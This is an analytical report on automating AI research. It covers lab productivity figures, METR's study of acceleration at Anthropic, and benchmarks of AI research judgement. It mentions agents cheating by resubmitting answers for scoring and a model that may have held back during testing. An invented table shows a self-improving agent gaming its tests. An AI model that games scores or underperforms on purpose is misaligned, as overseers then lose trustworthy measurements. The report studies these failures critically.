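Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), all but two thought it could lead to an intelligence explosion. The wording in the paper itself is weaker. There, all but two were comfortable discussing, "or at least speculating" about, an explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automation, and those two disliked the term. Only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but in 16 of the interviews the researcher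 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Nearly everyone seems to have thought an explosion possible, but this doesn't mean that 23 people expected one.

Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

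Most researchers at the frontier companies saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected the change to be gradual and complained of an "all or nothing view".

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. People at the labs said they had watched progress up close and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. One PhD student said that raising them in academia risks getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics answered that labs have investors to impress, and lab staff agreed that strong believers tend to leave academia for the labs. All of this is probably true. Lab researchers know more about the latest models and also have more incentive to believe in them, and 25 interviews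 can't show how much each affects their views.

The sample also leans towards people who were already interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. They had found many of the 25 through papers on self-improvement, related workshops or personal recommendations. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts into positions for the paper's charts. The interviews took place more than a year ago, a few months before Karpathy stopped typing his own code.

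## How much of AI research is automated now

Those interviews are more than a year old. The newer figures come mostly from the labs' internal data, which outsiders can rarely check. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, called a report published in October 2026 "a rare look" at how the companies are pursuing self-improving AI. The figures also measure very different things, such as an AI's share of the code, its hours of running time and its benchmark scores. All of these can rise steeply while research speeds up only a little.

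### Code and staff opinion at Anthropic

The best-known figure is the share of code written by AI. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But writing code is only part of research, and this measure counts an unimportant line the same as one that a training run depends on. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, however, so the estimate doesn't represent time saved for its staff.

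Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same essay gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the increase larger because output was already climbing in 2025. The company says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

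In a July note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if coding and everything else a researcher does matter equally, so that output is the square root of their product, then eight times as much code with everything else unchanged gives about 2.8 times the output.

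Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and much depends on whether work other than coding is a bottleneck. If every piece of research needed coding and other work in fixed, equal amounts, a researcher's output could only double even if coding took no time, and the amount of useful code could only double with it. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests either that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code has little value. One commenter on Kwa's note reported something like the second possibility, saying their team could test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

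In March, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

Outsiders were more sceptical. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the survey mostly captures "vibes" and doesn't clearly correspond to any particular notion of uplift (how much more someone produces with AI than without it). METR (2026) made similar criticisms in May of a different survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how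 hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Some of the samples are tiny. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an internal survey of 18 researchers, where one changed answer would move the result by more than five percentage points. One of the 18 thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers,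 and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. If the twelvefold figure is even roughly right, something other than staff output must be limiting Anthropic's progress, because its models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September, Anthropic published an index that grades its AI research and development by how large a part Claude plays. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision, while at a lower level it collaborates with researchers. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist that predicts autonomous recursive self-improvement in that year, reports that more than 90 percent of tasks were at the collaborating level or above. In August, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's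 main internal platform.

The index's main weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as the company acknowledges. Claude's share of tasks can also differ from its share of progress, since a few decisions can matter more than hundreds of routine experiments. Even if Claude led every task, people would still be supervising, so AI would not be improving itself without humans.

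Extrapolating from the index, Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, projects that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the tasks humans still do are about as easy to hand over as those already handed to Claude. They are probably harder, since people tend to delegate the easy tasks first.

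OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated research intern on its own measurements. The intern's tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. By August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday, therandomarchivist reports. This ratio measures only how long agents run, so it would rise if OpenAI left more of them running overnight, even if they produced nothing useful. Agents would be doing about three quarters of OpenAI's research only if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's.

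Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That counts only the successes, so the agents must have finished fewer than half of all such tasks without help. The figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 76 percent success rate in May, because Anthropic sorted its tasks by how open-ended they were.

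OpenAI also charts how often its models succeed on real research tasks, and Naam reads that chart as flat. If he is right, it is a reason for caution about the steep curves elsewhere. But a flat success rate shows stagnation only if the tasks stayed equally hard. Researchers may give harder problems to models they trust more, which could keep the rate level even as the models improve. If the same happened at Anthropic, its rising rate would understate its models' improvement.

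### Why OpenAI rated Astra High and Sol lower

In November 2026, OpenAI released two models, which it describes as GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a more efficient model for everyday work (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI reported its capability and safety tests of the models in the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17. It rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical", while Sol did not reach "High". Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI had released externally.

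The rating rests on five tests in two stages, which thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes from the card. In the initial stage, the model:

- reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and identifies what went wrong;
- writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.

In the secondary stage, it:

- cuts the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy (the NanoGPT test);
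- improves an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute;
- trains a model on data from machine-learning competitions, which OpenAI then ranks against reference solutions.

The NanoGPT results largely explain why the two models got different ratings. Astra reduced the training time by 42.87 percent on average and Sol by 14.59 percent, according to therandomarchivist. That means Astra made training about 1.75 times as fast and Sol about 1.17 times. Thezvi calls Astra's score a huge jump, but notes that the two models are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So Astra's advantage seems to lie more in particular kinds of research work than in general ability.

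In each of these tests, OpenAI supplies the problem and a way to score the answer, so the tests are better at measuring how well a model carries out research than how well it chooses what to research. They are also small. The NanoGPT test used short experiments on an H100, a common AI chip, and a trick that speeds up a tiny model may not speed up a frontier one. Thezvi thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough alongside OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi suspects that it held back on some of the biology questions, and if it did the same here, the scores are too low.

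Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026, roughly 17 times as much. Nobody thinks Anthropic's research as a whole improved nearly as much in that time, which is a good reason not to read Astra's rating as a measure of how fast OpenAI is moving.

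RSI Arena, published in October, comes a little closer to real AI research. It gave ten frontier AI agents a base language model and an experimental budget, and all ten turned the model into a working assistant, therandomarchivist reports. The best assistant, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 percent of the gap between the starting model and a reference assistant. That is a lot of post-training to do without a person, but people already knew how to build the reference assistant. A lab that wants a better model than any that exists has no such reference to aim for.

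### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The measures so far count inputs to research or score models on tasks. METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and why. At Anthropic's invitation, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data.

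METR measured the speed of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on this index after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wrote that "Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

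The result is less certain than that interval suggests. When METR varied its choices of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Thezvi adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the original Epoch index and has now caught up, so part of its faster climb could come from catching up in capability and resources and from a change of focus. A company can improve unusually fast while it catches up, even if AI hasn't sped up research in general.

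METR concludes overall that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Much of the evidence for a change in the rate of progress comes from unreleased models. Anthropic completed training runs for three of them between July and October and gave METR their scores. The company had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in an earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, and the newer models raised that estimate to 1.9. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change in the rate. METR's own tests of public models don't contradict the claim that progress has sped up, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

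Explaining the acceleration is harder than detecting it. METR is confident that a speed-up in the growth of training compute did not cause it, which partly answers the sceptics' objection that Anthropic was simply buying a lot more chips. Even very fast growth in training compute would not explain an acceleration if it had been just as fast before October 2025. But the finding covers only the compute used to train models, and more compute for researchers' experiments could also have helped.

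METR then looked at interviews, surveys and internal data, and found them consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That fits Todd's earlier conclusion that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview. If both are right, Anthropic's progress first sped up for other reasons, and AI's contribution grew afterwards.

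The estimate could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement elsewhere. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and some growth rates have risen further in recent months. The last two points come from *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's text on uncutnews.ch.

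METR had not expected to find an acceleration. The same text explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so speeding it up would take a remarkable increase in other inputs. Most of the staff on the project still came to believe in the acceleration after seeing the internal evidence, though some disagreement remained. The finding is a little more credible because it went against METR's expectations.

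The public can't see what changed their minds. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with the full version might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

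Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A company worried about faster AI research is right to keep methods for accelerating it private, but a company could use the same reasoning to hide almost any evidence about its own speed. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

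### Can "twice as fast" and "not yet twofold" both be true?

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it still maintained that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's estimate of 1.9, published six weeks later, covers acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's claim covers only the part that AI caused, so the two don't conflict, though many readers thought they did.

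To compare them, call the old pace 1. If the new pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by 0.72, to 1.72. This assumes that the causes add up. If they multiply instead, as they would if better tools made each additional researcher more productive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.67 (1.9 to the power of 0.8). The table does the same for the ends of METR's confidence interval.

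| Pace from all causes | AI alone, if causes add | AI alone, if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.28 |

On METR's central numbers, AI has not doubled Anthropic's pace, so the company's statement holds. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup, the total speedup would have to be about 2.25x (or 2.4x if the causes' effects multiply rather than add) for AI alone to have doubled the pace. Both figures are well within METR's interval, so the evidence doesn't rule this out.

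The calculation depends on several assumptions. The 80 percent is a guess, and it refers to the acceleration in October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. METR thinks AI had less effect at the start of that year, so AI's average effect over the year was probably below 1.7, and its effect by October may have been above 1.7. Both numbers are also reliable only if a point on the index means the same amount of progress in 2024 as in 2026.

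Some of the remaining difference is due to timing, since METR had scores from models that Anthropic finished training in September and October, and some is due to wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

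METR is surely right about that. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a factor of 1.3, and nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The distinction matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

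By the autumn of 2026, AI was making Anthropic's models improve an estimated 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast, with about 1.7 as the best guess. No comparable outside study exists for OpenAI or Google, and Google's own index showed no statistically significant acceleration up to October. Anthropic may be ahead of the others in using AI for research, or it may only be the one company that allowed an outside study.

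### The roles that people still hold

People at Anthropic still run the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting them and much less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

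The middle of the research cycle is the most automated part. AI writes most of the code, runs experiments, and can also design them for small problems. In an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Sarma and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The labs say that people also decide what counts as a better model and which ideas get a large share of the compute, work out why big training runs fail, and approve releases.

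## Can AI choose what to research?

Most of the roles people still hold depend on research judgement, which involves several abilities. A researcher has to find a problem worth solving, choose the next experiment, abandon an approach that isn't working, and recognise an important result. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another. Most recent studies test the choice of experiments, because a computer can often score it. Researchers know much less about whether AI can find a good problem.

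### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose better next steps than its own researchers. It took coding sessions from early 2026 in which researchers and Claude were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher went on a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that moment. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were rated better 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

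Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of winning. The result therefore doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time, but selecting for good choices skews that figure in the researchers' favour.

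A fair comparison would use moments picked at random. Suppose that every decision belonged to one of these two sets, and that Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the detours and 20 percent of the good choices. If a quarter of the researchers' decisions were detours, the model would win about 31 percent overall. It would win half only if about two thirds of their decisions were detours.

The judge is another source of distortion. It was shown how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it was comparing a real outcome with an imagined one. A sensible step that happened to fail can look foolish in hindsight. The judge might also favour ideas that resemble its own. Anthropic checked for this using the 127 good choices and found that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever the AI proposed, though a milder bias is still possible.

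The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran the experiments that models proposed instead of relying on imagined outcomes. They wrote eight research problems on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same second agent wrote the code in every run, so programming skill mattered much less. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

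Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), but its final results were only 1.14 times as good as theirs. Among leading models, compute efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure compute efficiency by comparing how long the model and the expert take to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. They measure final quality by comparing the scores at the end of the run, on a scale where a trivial solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

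Diminishing returns probably explain most of the difference. Scores tend to climb quickly and then flatten, so the last small gains take many hours. A model slightly better than the expert can therefore reach the expert's final score much earlier without finishing far above it. If each doubling of efficiency raised final quality by 15 percent, and efficiency doubled every 3 months, final quality would take about 15 months to double.

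The actual scores roughly fit this. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, efficiency relative to the experts rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while final quality rose about 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14.

The efficiency figure better indicates how much faster a lab could get through work of this kind, since doubling it has the same effect as doubling the speed of the chip. Final quality better indicates whether a model finds solutions that people would have missed, and on that measure its lead over the experts is small. The results vary enormously from one problem to another, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score.

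Choosing what to research includes knowing which experiments not to run. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the last score will repeat and the best prediction that random noise allows. If the trend continues, future models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. That is much slower than the three-month doubling suggests.

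### Abandoning a dead end

The human experts in TasteVal cancelled more than five experiments per run. Claude Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one, usually because of a bug and rarely because the idea looked bad. Some of this gap comes from working style, since Fable put several training runs into one experiment while the experts usually tested a single change at a time.

Failing to give up on an idea does more harm in a longer project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' two papers as they would conference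 submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, and the authors found them reasonable.

The problems began when early tests failed. One agent was supposed to design a way to detect when a model's data no longer resembles the data it was built for. It rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, even though it still had about 110 hours left. The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

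The agents therefore gave up on promising hypotheses too early and stuck with weak projects for too long. *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well agents interpret a pilot experiment, offers a useful rule for avoiding the first mistake. A result counts against a hypothesis only if the experiment could have detected the predicted effect and the result rules out an effect large enough to matter. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The agents often treated inconclusive results as refutations.

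They also had plenty of warning that the projects were going badly. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to submit something, so they couldn't report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team, which includes Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, had much the same result. Neither model is as capable as today's best models.

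Part of the weakness may be easy to fix. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and stopping conditions in advance, and it cancelled almost three times as many experiments as before. It was also about 1.4 times as efficient, but the uncertainty is large enough that efficiency may not have improved at all.

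Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the authors rejected, also took part in TasteVal, where its final results were about as good as the best experts' and it used only slightly more compute. It kept up with experts when it had a clear score to improve, but did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. The studies differ in other ways, including project length, but having a clear score seems to matter a great deal.

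Jaffe and Sherburn tested this more directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. The efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant. The human experts never attempted the harder version, so their performance might have fallen too.

### Recognising an important result

An apparent improvement can be luck, because training the same model twice rarely gives the same score. The strongest human experts in TasteVal measured this variation in their first experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A lab that rarely repeated its experiments could easily base its next model on a few lucky results.

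It is harder to test whether a model can tell that a genuine result is important. *TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and colleagues published in December 2025, measured a paper's importance by how quickly it gained citations. Models compared summaries of two papers and predicted which would gain citations faster. They were quite bad at it, but Mahajan and colleagues suspected that citations were a poor measure of importance. That seems right, since fashionable subjects attract citations and a lab's most valuable discovery may never appear in a paper.

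The rejected NeurIPS papers also offer some evidence that AI finds flaws more easily than it judges which ones ruin a paper. The AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts considered most serious, such as hand-picked test cases, but listed them among lots of minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight.

### Posing the problem

The most impressive results so far come from projects in which people chose the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem, how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

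They scored each method by how much of a performance gap it recovered. The gap runs from the weak teacher's own score to the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers. If these are 60 and 80, a method that scores 70 has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

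The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the two people worked on four of the most promising methods from earlier research, while the agents could try anything. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat.

People supplied the problem and the scoring, and also gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. When Wen and colleagues ran the agents without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and finished with a lower score.

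Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78 percent of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It gained only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough, and they note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

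*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and obedience to hidden malicious instructions. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept those that improved scores on several safety tests. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

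Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had only one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say this isn't a direct comparison.

In August, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Human guidance had helped in April, but it was a different kind of guidance. The April directions kept nine agents from all trying the same thing, whereas each August team got a single idea and had already surveyed the literature. The August agents also used a newer model.

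These methods got closer to real use than the April one did. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and it scored close to the version Anthropic released on the same ten failures. This doesn't show that the early version was as safe overall.

The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title adds "well-characterized", which is an important limitation. For each failure, somebody had already done most of the work of posing the problem by noticing that models misbehaved in a particular way, deciding that it mattered and building a test for it.

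In *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that the real question about the weak-to-strong project was when machines would be able to propose their own research directions effectively. He considered proposing directions the only meaningful role people had played in the project. Hassabis had made much the same point in Davos, saying that AI could not come up with the research question.

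*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closest to testing whether AI can choose what to research. The study gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77 percent. People clearly do better, but they also disagree quite often, even though the study kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Choosing between two finished proposals is easier than coming up with a good one.

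Coming up with a good problem may not require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model classify 540 of the AI solutions submitted in TasteVal. Some only adjusted known recipes, while others combined or modified published techniques. None contained an entirely new component. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72 percent of their solutions combined existing techniques. If ordinary AI research is mostly like this, AI could do a lot of it without inventing anything. However, TasteVal's problems gave people little time or reason to be original, so the results don't show whether AI could come up with something as original as the Transformer.

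### Is judgement just another skill?

Anthropic argues that research judgement may be one more skill that AI fails at and then learns. For choosing experiments, this argument looks quite strong because feedback is cheap and quick. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a lab could run thousands of similar exercises and train on the results. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that labs may not yet be training for this skill directly. If so, models have become this good at it mostly through general improvement.

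Wen and colleagues note that agents also log every failed attempt, while scientists usually publish only what worked. They say these logs could help train later agents. A model might learn from them when to give up on an approach, which people often learn only by wasting months.

Feedback on the choice of a research programme is much slower and more expensive. Even the three training runs that Anthropic completed between July and October 2026 would give a model very few examples to learn from. Each run also combines so many changes that it can be hard to tell which ones helped.

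A lab could instead train models to predict researchers' preferences. That would be quicker, but the models would learn the preferences of today's researchers, including the mistaken ones. It also isn't clear how much the skill would carry over to other tasks. In an online reply about *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that training on one hard-to-verify research test would easily improve performance on others, because if it did, models would probably be much stronger already.

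Human researchers get slow feedback too. None of them sees thousands of research programmes through to the end, yet some develop good judgement from papers, colleagues and a handful of projects. Slow feedback therefore doesn't make judgement impossible to learn. But today's models generally need many more examples than people do, so slow feedback could still delay them for years.

Wen and colleagues suggest that labs might not need much judgement if they try a diverse set of ideas, since a simple idea often beats an elegant one when somebody tests both. This works well when a test takes 30 minutes on one chip, but a lab can't try every idea in a frontier training run. Good judgement is therefore most valuable for those runs, which also provide the least feedback to learn it from.

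AI will probably match good researchers at choosing experiments well before it can be trusted to choose the problems. It arguably already matches them in TasteVal, on small problems with clear scores. The evidence on choosing problems is much weaker. None of these studies let an AI pick a research programme and then checked, months later, whether the work was worth the compute.

Clark nevertheless moved his preferred year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027 on October 12, after new results on AI's scientific creativity and research judgement, therandomarchivist reports. TasteVal, one of those results, is a good reason to worry less that AI will write excellent code but choose useless experiments. It is much weaker evidence on the question he raised in April, because people wrote all eight of its problems.

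## Can AI check its own improvements?

People also wrote the scoring for those eight problems. In a loop without people, the AI would have to judge whether each new version was better than the last before keeping it, so the loop can only be as good as its evaluator. A scoring error also does more harm in a loop than in a single experiment, because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next.

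### How the score and the skill come apart

Suppose a coding agent must solve 100 programming problems, and tests that it can read determine whether each answer counts as right. In each round, the agent proposes two changes to itself. One makes it a better programmer. The other is a trick that helps it pass these particular tests, such as recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The loop keeps whichever change raises the score more. The numbers below are invented.

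| Round | Gain in score from the genuine change | Gain in score from the trick | Change kept | Score | Problems it can really solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | Genuine | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Genuine | 62 | 62 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Trick | 65 | 62 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | Trick | 71 | 60 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | Trick | 77 | 58 |

For the first two rounds, the loop works as intended because genuine improvements are still the easiest way to raise the score. After that, genuine improvements get harder to find, while tricks get easier to find because the agent looking for the next change already has a trick built in. In the last two rounds, the tricks also clutter the code so much that the agent loses two real solutions each round. By round 5 the score has risen by 27 points, but the agent is no better than it was after round 1. Someone who saw only the score would think progress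 had picked up again after a slow third round.

Now suppose the loop scores each version on different problems, which the agent never sees. The tricks don't raise the score on these problems, so the loop keeps the genuine change every time and the agent ends up solving 66 problems. Its score is 11 points lower than before, but it can solve eight more problems.

Luck can have a similar effect even if the agent never cheats. A loop that tests many versions and keeps the highest scorer will partly select for good luck. If 100 versions were equally good and their scores varied randomly along a bell curve, the winner would on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above its true level. Testing the winner again on fresh problems would show how much of the gain was real.

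### Tests outside the loop and inside it

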